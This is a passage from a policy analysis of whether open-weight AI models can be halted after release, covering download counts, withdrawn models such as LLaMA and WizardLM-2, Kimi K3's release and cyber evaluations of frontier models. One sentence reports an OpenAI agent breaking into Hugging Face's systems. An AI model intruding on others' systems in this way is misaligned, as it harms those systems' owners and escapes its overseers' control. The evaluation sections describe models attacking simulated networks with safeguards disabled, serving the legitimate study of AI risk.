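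Download counts can also understate use. Lambert and Brand point out that a company can download a model once and run it on as many machines as it likes, and that cloud services may store their own copies for customers. These copies get the most use but barely add to the download count, so nobody can use a download total to work out how far a halt would reach.

### Qwen's steady stream of derivatives

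People publish new derivatives of Qwen models every day, whereas R1's came in a burst after one release. In its summer 2026 report, quoted by Constellation Research, Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen models and 82,506 of Google's. People added between 180 and 210 Qwen derivatives a day throughout the first seven months of the year, or between 38,000 and 45,000 in total, which is at least a quarter of all Qwen derivatives.

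This is more than twice R1's daily rate in its first week, but Alibaba has published over 460 Qwen models. On average, each gained less than one derivative every two days, compared with about ten a day for each of DeepSeek's eight models. A new model can acquire derivatives far faster than the average model in an established family, at least for a week or two.

Alibaba claims more than 300,000 derivatives of its models, about twice Hugging Face's number, according to *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026). Its count may include derivatives on other platforms, or ones whose uploaders did not name a parent model. Alibaba also has a commercial interest in a high figure.

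Researchers also disagree on what counts as a derivative. Lambert and Brand exclude GGUF files, conversions for Apple computers, and anything with five downloads or fewer. They want to know which models other developers build on, and a compressed copy adds nothing new. When planning for a halt, compressed copies should count because they work without the original. Lambert and Brand's rules would exclude much of R1's first-week total of 550 derivatives.

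Developers also don't control most compressed versions of their models. The AI Wire reports that Qwen published only 54 of the 28,531 GGUF conversions of its models. Specialist accounts publish many of the rest and attract a large share of downloads. Longpre and colleagues found that LM Studio's community account had 16.4 percent of all downloads of models created in the year to August 2025, compared with 9.6 percent for DeepSeek and 4.6 percent for Qwen. An authority could therefore make a model much harder to find by starting with the few most popular accounts.

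According to The AI Wire, none of the 25 most downloaded models on the Hub in the summer of 2026 came out that year, and thirteen dated from 2022. One small model that helps search programs compare sentences had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months. Models with under a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights) accounted for 83 percent of all downloads ever, and those with more than 100 billion accounted for 1 percent. R1 and gpt-oss-120b are both in this largest group, and so, most likely, is any open-weight model powerful enough for a government to want to halt it.

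### A score for the first three months

Large new models need a fairer comparison, and the ATOM Project, which Lambert set up to encourage investment in open models, has proposed one. Lambert (2026), in *Relative Adoption Metric (RAM)*, introduced a score meant to reveal within 30 to 90 days whether a model is on course to become one of the most important of its size. In Lambert and Brand's current version,

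score = D(t) / C₁₀(t)

where D(t) is the number of downloads the model has t days after its release, and C₁₀(t) is the tenth-highest number that leading models of similar size had at the same age. A score above 1 means that the model is ahead of that tenth place. On day 30, gpt-oss-120b had 2.7 million downloads and the tenth-highest figure was about 206,000, so it scored 13.

| Model | Day 7 | Day 30 | Day 90 |
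|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 19.2 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| GLM-5 | 5.9 | 20.2 | 7.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.6 | 6.4 | 9.6 |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 4.2 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Unlike the raw totals, the score corrects for size and age, but it depends heavily on the comparison group. Lambert's first version compared each model with the median of the ten most downloaded models in its size class. In that version, gpt-oss-120b scored 43 on day 7, more than twice its present score, with the same downloads.

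First-week figures can also mislead. MiniMax M2.1 started well ahead of Kimi K2.5 but had fallen far behind it by day 30. Waiting longer helps, though not always. DeepSeek V3.2 still scored below 1 on day 90, when it had 648,000 downloads, and Lambert and Brand describe it as underperforming. Yet it had 16 million in their list for 23 May 2026, the fourth-highest total among the largest models. Automatic downloads may account for part of that increase, but anyone relying on the 90-day score would have underestimated how widely the model would spread.

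A model can also keep spreading while people wait for the score to decide whether to halt it. Between day 30 and day 90, when the score is supposed to become informative, gpt-oss-120b gained another 7.6 million downloads.

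## Open models that were withdrawn after people had copied them

DeepSeek and OpenAI wanted people to copy R1 and gpt-oss, but Meta and Microsoft have both tried to take back models or software that outsiders already had. Neither Meta nor Microsoft recovered the copies, and neither seems to have published a count of them.

| | LLaMA (Meta) | WizardLM-2 (Microsoft) | VibeVoice (Microsoft) |
|---|---|---|---|
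| Release | 24 February 2023, to approved researchers | 15 April 2024, to everyone | 25 August 2025, to everyone |
| First removal | about 5 March 2023 | within hours | 4 September 2025 |
| Time from release | about 9 days | hours | 10 days |
| What the developer went after | a download link, then copies on other sites | its own published weights | its own published code |

### LLaMA, 2023

Meta offered LLaMA, a family of four language models, to researchers who applied for access and accepted a non-commercial licence, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. CyberScoop reported in *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* that someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan on Friday 3 March, a week after the release. The files spread by BitTorrent, in which people who have a file send pieces of it directly to others. No central server holds the file, so nobody can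 stop its distribution.

The leaker had accidentally included the personal download link that Meta had sent them. Shawn Presser, an independent researcher who posts as shawwn, published a short script, *llama-dl*, that used this link to download all 235 gigabytes from Meta's servers in under two hours. Meta closed the link within a couple of hours, which disabled every copy of the script. But Presser already had the files, and in an interview describes leaving a party at about two in the morning to upload them to Cloudflare's storage service (shawwn, 2023). The script worked again 90 minutes later. The closest thing to a public count of its users is Presser's guess that there were thousands.

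Meta never stopped offering LLaMA to researchers. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* quotes a statement in which Meta conceded that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" but defended its way of releasing models. Within about a week of the leak, Meta was also asking websites to remove copies. Hugging Face's staff posted one of these requests publicly, in osanseviero's *Legal issue(s)*, and Hugging Face's chief executive warned users not to upload the weights.

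The largest removal followed a copyright complaint about Presser's script, which a contractor acting for Meta sent to GitHub on 20 March, 17 days after the leak. The complaint, *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), also alleged that most of the script's forks, which are copies made by other users that GitHub links to the original project, infringed Meta's rights. GitHub therefore applied the complaint to the whole network of 403 projects.

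That is less than it sounds, because the projects contained only a script and the weights were stored elsewhere. As long as the scripts pointed at Presser's storage, a successful complaint to Cloudflare would have disabled nearly all of them, as closing Meta's link had. Presser's project is now back on GitHub.

Copies on Hugging Face had no such trail, because people uploaded them separately. Someone first uploaded one copy, *decapoda-research-llama-7B-hf*, two days after the leak, according to its history (baffo32, 2023). It has since moved to a different account. A more popular copy, huggyllama's *llama-7b*, had 193,615 downloads in one month in early 2025, and its page listed 610 derivatives, mostly adapters, which are small add-on files that change how a model behaves. In 2026 the copy still had 189,033 downloads in a month, though many may be automatic. On the page, huggyllama asks people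 to use the files only if Meta has given them access.

Meta may not have tried hard to remove the copies. The owner of another copy, *LLama 7B Hugging Face model*, offers to delete it if it breaks any rules, so one message might have been enough. In a June 2023 letter from the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), two US senators asked Meta how many researchers it had approved and what it had done to track the copies. Six weeks later, according to Latent Space, Meta released Llama 2, a stronger model, for commercial use. After that it had little reason to remove copies of the older one. The surviving copies are therefore weak evidence of what a determined search would have achieved.

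The removals may have deterred some casual users. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told CyberScoop that the leak had left LLaMA in "the worst place of all", still fairly closed to the general public but accessible to any malicious person who looked for it. Removing the easy links moves a model closer to that position.

Skilled users also had a good working copy of LLaMA for almost two weeks before Meta's notice reached GitHub. At first many users thought the model was poor, because the code Meta supplied had badly chosen settings. By 5 March someone was running a compressed version of the largest model on a rented chip for $1.50 an hour, and by 7 March shawwn had linked to better settings.

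### WizardLM-2, 2024

A Microsoft research team in Beijing published the weights of two WizardLM-2 models, and Microsoft deleted them a few hours later. In an apology still on its Hugging Face page, the team said it had "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, which checks how readily a model produces abusive or otherwise offensive text. According to a report quoted in Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024), Microsoft required its Deployment Safety Board to approve every model before publication.

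The team promised to republish the models as soon as they had passed the test. It apparently never did, and in May 2025 its members left for the Chinese company Tencent, as Wiggers (2025) reported in *Tencent hires WizardLM team, a Microsoft AI group with an odd history*.

By then the models had long been available elsewhere. Several people had downloaded the weights in the few hours before the deletion and re-uploaded them, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. One of those copies, alpindale's *WizardLM-2-8x22B*, was still on Hugging Face in 2026, with 9,808 downloads in a month. The copy is legal because the team had released both models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute them.

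Cloud companies kept the larger model running for people without the hardware to run it themselves. OctoAI had only just launched the model when Microsoft withdrew it, but kept offering it and noted that the removal had led to "a surge in interest". It listed the model as "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned", so a search of its service for "WizardLM" would have missed it. At least one company was still serving the model on OpenRouter on 18 November 2026, 31 months after the withdrawal, according to OpenRouter's *WizardLM-2 8x22B* (2024).

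OctoAI also had a testing company, Vijil, run the missing toxicity test that week. Vijil gave three models 9,900 prompts in nine categories. OctoAI published average pass rates of 98.3 percent for WizardLM-2, 89.5 percent for the model that Microsoft's team had started from, and 92.9 percent for Mixtral 8x7B-Instruct, a model from the French developer Mistral. The last figure is a mistake, because averaging the nine categories reproduces the other two figures but gives 98.5 percent for Mixtral. WizardLM-2 therefore did about as well as Mixtral, which was already widely used.

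OctoAI was selling access to WizardLM-2, so it had an interest in a good result, and toxicity is only one kind of danger. Still, the spread of these two models probably did little harm. Microsoft couldn't have known that at the time because it hadn't run the toxicity test.

The withdrawal did work on the third model, whose weights were not yet public and don't seem to have come out since. But it also harmed people who had nothing to do with the mistake, because the team's older models disappeared from Hugging Face as well. Those models had more than 100,000 downloads a month between them, and their removal disrupted many open-source projects, as Hugging Face's chief executive complained in remarks reported by *Tencent Hires WizardLM Team from Microsoft AI*.

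### VibeVoice, 2025

Microsoft's VibeVoice turns text into speech and can produce a 90-minute conversation between four speakers. Microsoft removed the code because it had discovered uses "inconsistent with the stated intent", according to the 5 September entry in the log on its *VibeVoice* (2025) page. Microsoft didn't describe the misuse there, but the obvious worry is imitation of real people's voices.

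The volunteers who maintain one copy record in their *VibeVoice* (2025) log that Microsoft's project page disappeared on 4 September, that they made a backup that day, and that the page returned on the 5th without the code. In its original statement, preserved in another copy, Microsoft said it had "disabled this repo until we are confident" about its use. The current version includes no condition for the code's return, so an apparent pause seems to have become permanent.

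Microsoft stopped working on the code after the withdrawal, but the volunteers continued. Their version now lets users train the model further on a new voice, which makes imitation easier. In 2026 the seven-billion-parameter model was also still on Hugging Face as Bezzam's *VibeVoice-7B-hf*, which works with the site's standard software. A casual user who finds only Microsoft's page may give up, but anyone who searches a little further will find a version with more features than the one Microsoft removed.

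Microsoft kept more control over its next release by restricting it from the first download. In December 2025 it published a smaller speech model with a fixed set of voices, to reduce the risk of deepfakes, and asked people who wanted a custom voice to contact the team. A determined user may still find a way around the restriction.

### DeepSeek's app in Italy and South Korea

Italy and South Korea also acted against DeepSeek within a month of R1's release in January 2025, but their orders concerned its app and the personal data it collected.

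Italy's Garante issued its order against DeepSeek ten days after R1's release, whereas it had taken 121 days from release to block ChatGPT in 2023. On 28 January it sent DeepSeek questions about its use of personal data and allowed 20 days for a reply, according to Garante's *AI* (2025). DeepSeek replied the next day that it did not operate in Italy and that European data protection law did not apply to it. The Garante found the reply wholly inadequate and issued the order on 30 January.

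Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) ordered DeepSeek to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy immediately, under threat of fines and criminal penalties. DeepSeek had already removed its app from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores, but the website still worked for people who had registered earlier. It is unclear how many such users there were. The Garante's press release, *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025), says only that millions of people had downloaded the software within days of its global release.

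South Korea acted more slowly and more gently. Its data protection commission recommended a suspension, DeepSeek agreed, and the app was removed from the country's app stores at 6 p.m. on 15 February (Fortune, 2025), 26 days after R1's release. An outside firm estimated that DeepSeek had about 1.2 million smartphone users in South Korea in late January, according to the Associated Press's *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns* (2025).

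The suspension stopped new downloads but left installed apps and the website working, so it had practically no effect on existing users. The commission advised people to delete the app or keep personal information out of it. It chose not to impose a full ban because that "could be controversial" before it had established whether DeepSeek was liable, according to The Korea Daily's *Korea suspends DeepSeek app downloads over user data transfer to ByteDance*.

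In April the commission found that DeepSeek had sent users' data to four companies in China and the United States without proper consent (Korea JoongAng Daily, *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information*, 2025). The data included what people had typed into the chatbot. DeepSeek published a Korean privacy policy and let users refuse the transfers. It brought the app back on 28 April after 72 days (The Asia Business Daily, *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*). The commission could not yet confirm that DeepSeek had deleted the data it had already sent abroad.

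Neither regulator tried to remove R1's weights, and they had no reason to. Both were enforcing data protection law, and a user worried about privacy could avoid sending data to DeepSeek by running a downloaded copy on their own computer. If the danger had been something R1 itself could do, the same orders would have been nearly useless, because outsiders had published more than 550 derivatives before Italy sent its questions.

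### Where the spread can still be slowed

Hosting sites can probably do the most to limit the spread of a withdrawn model. GitHub took down the LLaMA network of 403 projects after a single complaint, and it has plenty of practice. It took down 20,517 projects over copyright complaints in 2023, according to TorrentFreak (2024). The LLaMA network made up about 2 percent of that total.

A hosting site can easily miss re-uploads with no recorded link to the original. It could find exact copies by comparing files, but compressed or retrained versions are different files and would need a more elaborate search. Copyright is also a poor tool for getting copies removed. Nobody has settled whether it protects model weights, and a developer that has given everyone permission to redistribute a model can't easily object when they do. Microsoft had no obvious copyright case against the WizardLM-2 copies.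 A government worried about a dangerous model would need a power that doesn't depend on who owns the files.

Cloud companies are easy to find, and most people can do little with a large model without them, but some have kept offering models after the developers withdrew them. OctoAI kept WizardLM-2 running, and in 2026 Featherless offered both *WizardLM-2-8x22B* (2024) and *decapoda-research-llama-7B-hf*, a re-uploaded copy of the first LLaMA. No government had told either company to stop, so these cases show only that a developer's withdrawal of a model isn't enough to make hosts drop it. Fable 5's hosts switched it off within hours, but they depended on Anthropic for the model. A company that already holds a legal copy of the weights would probably stop offering the model only if directly ordered to.

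Apple and Google can keep an app from nearly every new phone user in a country within an evening. The South Korean case is good evidence of both how quickly this works and how limited it is. App stores matter for a product like DeepSeek's chatbot, but they do almost nothing to stop the spread of model weights, which people get elsewhere.

Licences mostly restrain people who have something to lose. Even shawwn, while helping strangers download LLaMA, warned that anyone who charged for access to it should expect to hear from Meta's lawyers. That risk may have kept large companies away from the leaked model, though it has not stopped Featherless. For Llama 2, Meta asked people for their contact details before they downloaded the weights from its official page. This gives a developer a list of first recipients to warn if it later finds a fault, but doesn't show who they passed the files to. Meta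 also had a list of approved recipients for the first LLaMA, which leaked anyway.

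## Kimi K3: eleven days between launch and open weights

Moonshot AI, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, launched Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. For those eleven days, it could have kept the weights from spreading by not uploading them, an option Meta and Microsoft no longer had.

Demand for the hosted model surged within 48 hours, according to The Standard (2026), and Moonshot suspended new subscriptions to protect the service for people who had already paid. Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, dates the pause to about 20 July. The weights still came out on time. hfviewer's *Kimi K3, previewed* (2026) gave the announced release time as 00:00 UTC on 27 July, and LLM Gateway's *Kimi K3 Open Weights Are Out* (2026) reports that they appeared on the evening of 26 July, US time, which is consistent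 with the announcement.

The shortage of computing power was a reason to publish the weights. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Krywko that open weights let a developer use the capacity "that other people have invested in and built up". Moonshot announced the successor, K3.1 Pro, on 24 October and again released the weights eleven days later, on 4 November.

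### A halt window with a published closing time

Until 27 July, K3's weights were on computers controlled by Moonshot or by partners it had chosen. An order that Moonshot obeyed would have reached practically every copy, so the halt window for the weights lasted eleven days. Its end date was public, and Hugging Face's *Kimi-K3* (2026) showed a countdown. With less than two days left, 230 people had signed up to be notified when the weights were released "right here on this page".

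Few developers have given so much warning before releasing a model's weights. Z.AI published GLM-5.2's weights three days after subscribers got the model, and DeepSeek released R1's weights on launch day.

Holding back the weights would also have caused very little disruption, because Moonshot could have kept the hosted model running for everyone already using K3. Most of the harm would have fallen on Moonshot, which would have broken a public promise and stayed short of computing power while, according to The Standard, it was discussing a share listing with Goldman Sachs.

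Some partners may have had the weights early. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, found seven companies offering the model on OpenRouter on 27 July. Feng (2026), in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*, reported that platforms running on Alibaba's and Huawei's own chips were also ready for K3 by the next day. This doesn't prove early access, because a well-connected company could have downloaded the files and started within hours. But a careful halt order would have covered both Moonshot and its partners.

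### A safety test with four days to spare

Two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart (CAISI), tested K3 before its weights were released. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* came out on 23 July 2026.

In one test, models tried to exploit 41 known weaknesses in V8, the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser, and were scored on how far they got towards a working attack. K3 scored 32 percent, while GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at hacking, scored 24 percent. K3 never achieved the most serious result, running code of the attacker's choice on the target, which the best models managed for 20 of the 41 weaknesses on average.

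The other test was an attack on a simulated company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best American models between steps 28 and 29. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders and a planted way in, so the result shows at most a threat to small, badly protected systems.

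These results were weak grounds for stopping the release, because four hosted models on public sale had already completed the same network. But developers can withdraw hosted models, and those models run behind safeguards, which the testers had switched off for the American ones. K3's own safeguards did not prevent it from attempting the attacks. GLM-5.2 is the fairer comparison, and K3 beat it on both tests. The release therefore moderately raised the level of hacking ability that would remain available after any halt.

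The assessment covered only hacking, and the testers ran a limited selection of tasks because of how K3 was hosted. AISI, the British institute, planned to test K3 the same way as earlier open-weight models once the weights were public. Testers could then run the model on their own machines, but this better test would come too late for its results to keep the weights private. Moonshot could have avoided this by giving the institutes the weights in advance.

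If the July test had found something alarming, four days would probably have been enough time for the US government to act, judging by the speed of the order against Fable 5. But nobody within US jurisdiction could have kept K3's weights private.

### Washington debated use, not release

On 20 July, Axios reported that parts of the Trump administration were reviving plans for de facto bans on foreign open models, according to Zhang (2026), in *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. A Chinese-language summary, 华侨网's *下黑手！Kimi K3发布后，美国政府被曝考虑对中国AI模型实施限制措施* (2026), lists what officials had considered in 2025:

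- putting several Chinese AI developers on the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell them;
- publishing official warnings about those developers;
- making American companies guarantee the security of any Chinese model they use and accept liability for leaked data;
- using the Commerce Department's powers over supply chains against Chinese open models.

Officials who feared it would stifle innovation stopped the supply-chain plan after draft rules had been written. One of Axios' sources said that a leading AI developer or one of its allies proposed a ban on open models every three to five months. American developers compete with these models, so their warnings deserve some suspicion.

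The four measures would have applied to Americans who sold things to Moonshot or used its models, and none would have required Moonshot to keep the weights private. The supply-chain powers might have covered Hugging Face, which is based in New York, but Moonshot could have put the files on a server in China instead. Fable 5's developer, by contrast, was an American company.

Two days later Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of using restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models" (*Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive disagreed (Stan, *White House*, 2026). Kratsios also said that Moonshot had distilled Fable 5, meaning it trained K3 on Fable 5's answers. Fable 5 had been on public sale for only about 18 days before K3's launch, which makes large-scale copying harder but not impossible. If Kratsios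 is right, some of Fable 5's abilities are now in weights that nobody can recall. The accusation might have justified penalties, but it gave the US government no control over files held in Beijing.

The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission order a general-purpose model off the EU market, but under the Act's original timetable this power began on 2 August 2026, six days after Kimi K3's weights came out.

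China had authority over Moonshot, but Chinese officials wanted the release. The Beijing municipal government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) promoted K3 two days after the launch. At a conference in Shanghai that month, President Xi Jinping called for open-source AI and, according to Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026), warned countries against stretching the idea of national security.

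Silicon Valley was divided. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, thought K3 was a very good model but argued that a world dominated by open-weight models could end in "full AI communism". The commentary *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026) argued that an American ban would leave everyone else free to use the model, put American researchers at a disadvantage and damage safety talks with Beijing. It added that Hugging Face had used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when an OpenAI agent broke into its systems that month.

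The commentary is right that a ban on American use could not remove the danger. It is less persuasive about the days before 27 July, when a delay agreed with Beijing would have applied everywhere. There is no public sign that anyone asked for one, although the request could have been made in the safety talks. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by 15 October the US government had neither put the Chinese open-weight developers on the Entity List nor imposed a general ban. It relied on government purchasing bans and support for American open models, while Anthropic made its own models harder to distil.

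### Size limits running the model more than copying it

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its files take up 1.56 terabytes. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which means most of its parameters are divided into 896 groups, or experts, and each token passes through only 16 of them. About 104 billion parameters are active at a time, according to *Kimi-K3*, DD54's copy of Moonshot's description. This saves computation but not much memory, because the next token may need different experts. The weights alone would need twenty of Nvidia's H100 accelerators, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each.

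Compression reduces the hardware needed to run Kimi K3. Unsloth's *Kimi K3* offers a 594-gigabyte version that stores most weights in about one bit each. Its "top-1" accuracy is roughly 78.9 percent, apparently the share of tokens for which its first choice matches the full model's. In Unsloth's *1-bit Kimi K3 vs Claude Opus 5 vs GPT 5.6*, this version produced 36 tokens a second on four of Nvidia's newer B200 accelerators. In *Kimi-K3-GGUF*, qtum ran other compressed versions on a single machine with eight H100s and two terabytes of ordinary memory.

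Running K3 at home is barely practical. Faizee's *Kimi K3 GGUF* lists 610 gigabytes of combined memory as the minimum for the smallest version. It also mentions an Apple computer with 64 gigabytes that ran K3 by constantly reading weights from its drive. This is extremely slow, but it means there is no firm lower limit on the hardware.

Copying the files is much easier. Downloading S bytes at b bits per second takes 8S / b seconds. The table compares a fast but ordinary home connection with one a data centre might have, assuming both run at full speed throughout.

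| Model | Size | At 100 megabits a second | At 10 gigabits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full K3 | 1,560 GB | 34 h 40 min | 21 min |
| Smallest Unsloth version | 594 GB | 13 h 12 min | 8 min |
| A model small enough for a laptop | 16 GB | 21 min | 13 seconds |

Downloading the full model at home would take a day and a half, which might deter people who are only curious. A company with a fast connection could have downloaded it within 21 minutes of the release, so the model's size added very little to the halt window. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) reports that Moonshot also made the model easier to run by publishing some of its own software.

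### From seven hosts to nineteen

Nobody seems to have published a count of K3's hosts after a week or a month. OpenRouter had seven on the first day. Nvidia opened a trial service for the model, *Kimi-K3*, on 20 August. By late October, the hosts included Amazon, Databricks and DigitalOcean, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). In November, OpenRouter's *MoonshotAI* page listed 19 companies.

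Use of K3 was spread widely among the hosts. The marketplace page lists 28 offers, counting different speeds from the same company separately. The busiest handled only 14.4 percent of K3's tokens, compared with 55.5 percent for the busiest offer of Fable 5. Authorities would have had to stop the five busiest offers to interrupt half of K3's use on the marketplace, and the fourteen busiest to interrupt 90 percent. Even then, the remaining hosts could have taken over some of the requests.

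Compressed versions appeared quickly but in small numbers. AtomicChat's *Kimi-K3-GGUF* was online by the day after the release, and the same account had a copy of the original weights. Unsloth's versions followed on 29 July, and GrEarl's *Kimi-K3-GGUF* within days. About a week after the release, hudabey's *Kimi-K3-GGUF* added a conversion that kept the original precision. There were certainly others, but no total for the first week or month is available. By comparison, R1 had more than 550 derivatives after a week, many made from small models that a hobbyist could compress at home, whereas few people have the equipment to compress K3 and check the result.

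The licence gives Moonshot some knowledge of the larger hosts. Under the terms on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page, a company that sells access to the model must sign a separate agreement if it and its affiliates have had revenue above $20 million in any twelve months. Companies are exempt if they only pass on requests or if they build K3 into a specific feature of their own product. Very large products must display the name "Kimi K3". Anyone may run the model internally without telling Moonshot.

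The licence has no clause for recalling the model. The separate agreements might contain one, and Moonshot would at least know who signed them. It would have no list of small hosts or private users.

### Who could still be found

A US ban on K3 would have been easier to enforce than Uko (2026) suggested in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, which warned that open weights could make a ban nearly impossible to enforce. Most people can use a model of this size only through companies that sell access, and those companies have to advertise it. If the US government had passed a suitable rule, it could probably have removed K3 from large American clouds within days. Hosts in China would have continued to offer the model, and not all of them depend on American hardware, because K3 runs on Alibaba's and Huawei's chips.

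Organisations that run K3 on their own machines are harder to find. Suppliers know who bought eight or more accelerators, and cloud companies know who rents them, so an authority could list possible users. It would still have to find out which ones were running K3, since thousands of other programs need the same machines.

Officials enforcing a halt could not find people who only store the weights. The full model fits on a two-terabyte drive, and anyone with a copy can wait for cheaper hardware or rent accelerators for a few days. A cloud company might notice the model running on rented accelerators, but only if it checked what its customers ran.

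Even the list of possible users would be useless for a model that runs on a laptop, such as gpt-oss-20b, because it would include nearly everyone with a decent computer. Hugging Face could remove the main download page, but an authority would then have almost nobody else to send an order to.

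## Claude Mythos Preview: how long before other models catch up

Even if an authority could find and delete every copy of a model, other developers could still build one with the same capabilities, through their own research or by training on answers they collected from the halted model. Halting one model therefore only delays the spread of its capabilities, and the length of the delay depends on how far ahead the model was.

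Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic never put on general sale, is a good case for estimating how long other models take to catch up. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it in April 2026 and had tested several of its rivals by December.

### Who had access

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It considered the model so good at hacking that the software industry needed time to prepare. In a passage that Willison quotes, the company predicted that such abilities would soon spread, perhaps to people who would use them less carefully.

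So Anthropic offered the model only through Project Glasswing, a programme for defending important software. The eleven launch partners besides Anthropic were the cloud companies Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the hardware makers Apple, Nvidia, Cisco and Broadcom, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They used the model to search their own code for weaknesses, with up to $100 million in credits from Anthropic. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations, as it announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

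At launch, Anthropic estimated that another company would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out the same month, and some commentators thought it had already caught up.

### Seven months ahead of the trend

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates two skills an attacker needs: finding a weakness in software and writing an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the weakness.

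For exploits, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into a single score and plotted each model's score against its release date. Since early 2025, the scores had risen roughly in a straight line. A model's lead over the trend, in months, is the number of points it scores above the line divided by the line's monthly rise. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead (90 percent confidence interval, 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

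On this estimate, ordinary progress would have produced a model as good at exploits as Mythos Preview in about November 2026 (interval: July 2026 to May 2027). OpenAI needed less time because GPT-5.5 was also ahead of the trend, though it trailed Mythos Preview by about four months of ordinary progress.

Epoch AI gives two reasons why the models had looked equal. Some early comparisons used an internal version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners. Both models also scored near the maximum on several benchmarks, which hid the difference between them.

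Mythos Preview's lead in finding weaknesses is much less certain. The number of serious flaws publicly recorded by 21 large organisations was 142 percent above the 2025 average in April and 262 percent above it in May. But those organisations were spending far more on looking for flaws, and older models might have found many of the same ones with the same budget. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software that other AI tools had already searched, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The security startup AISLE claims that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to advertise Mythos Preview. Halting Mythos Preview would have done little to stop people using the abilities that other models already had.

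### The network tests

AISI's tests measure whether a model can carry out a whole attack by itself. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, AISI used the same 32-step attack on a simulated company network that it later used to test Kimi K3. Mythos Preview got ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. It completed the attack in three of them, which no model had done before, and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

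AISI then tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the attack in six of ten attempts, compared with three for GPT-5.5, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The newer version also completed a simulation of an industrial control system that every earlier model had failed. GPT-5.5 had therefore matched the early version of Mythos Preview within weeks, but not the newer one.

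UK AISI and CAISI noted in their assessment of Kimi K3 that by late July, the best publicly released hosted models were completing the 32-step attack in six or seven of ten attempts. These models may include Anthropic's Fable 5, so the figures don't prove that a competitor had caught up. Better evidence comes from CyScenarioBench, a set of complete attack tasks developed by the testing company Irregular. Epoch AI lists Mythos Preview at 29.2 percent. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives 27 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was selling by July, and 59 percent for the later GPT-6 Astra. If the benchmark stayed the same, OpenAI had nearly caught up with Mythos Preview after three months and later far surpassed it.

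The 32-step network had become too easy to distinguish between the best models, so AISI built harder ones. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design and build, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). AISI had planted a way into earlier networks but did not do so for this one, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, at median costs of $429 and $168 respectively.

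| Model | Result published in 2026 | Simulated network | Completed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, early version | April | 32 steps | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | by June | 32 steps | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | by June | 32 steps | 3 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | July | 32 steps | 1 of 10 |
| Mythos 5 | December | one of three harder networks | 2 of 10 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | December | the same harder network | 3 of 10 |
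| GPT-6 Astra | December | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Even Zero Energy was easier to attack than a well-run company's network. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the main reasons: the network had automatic protection but nobody responding to alarms, its software lacked recent security updates, and a setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. AISI had also switched off the OpenAI models' safeguards, so a customer would not have got the same results.

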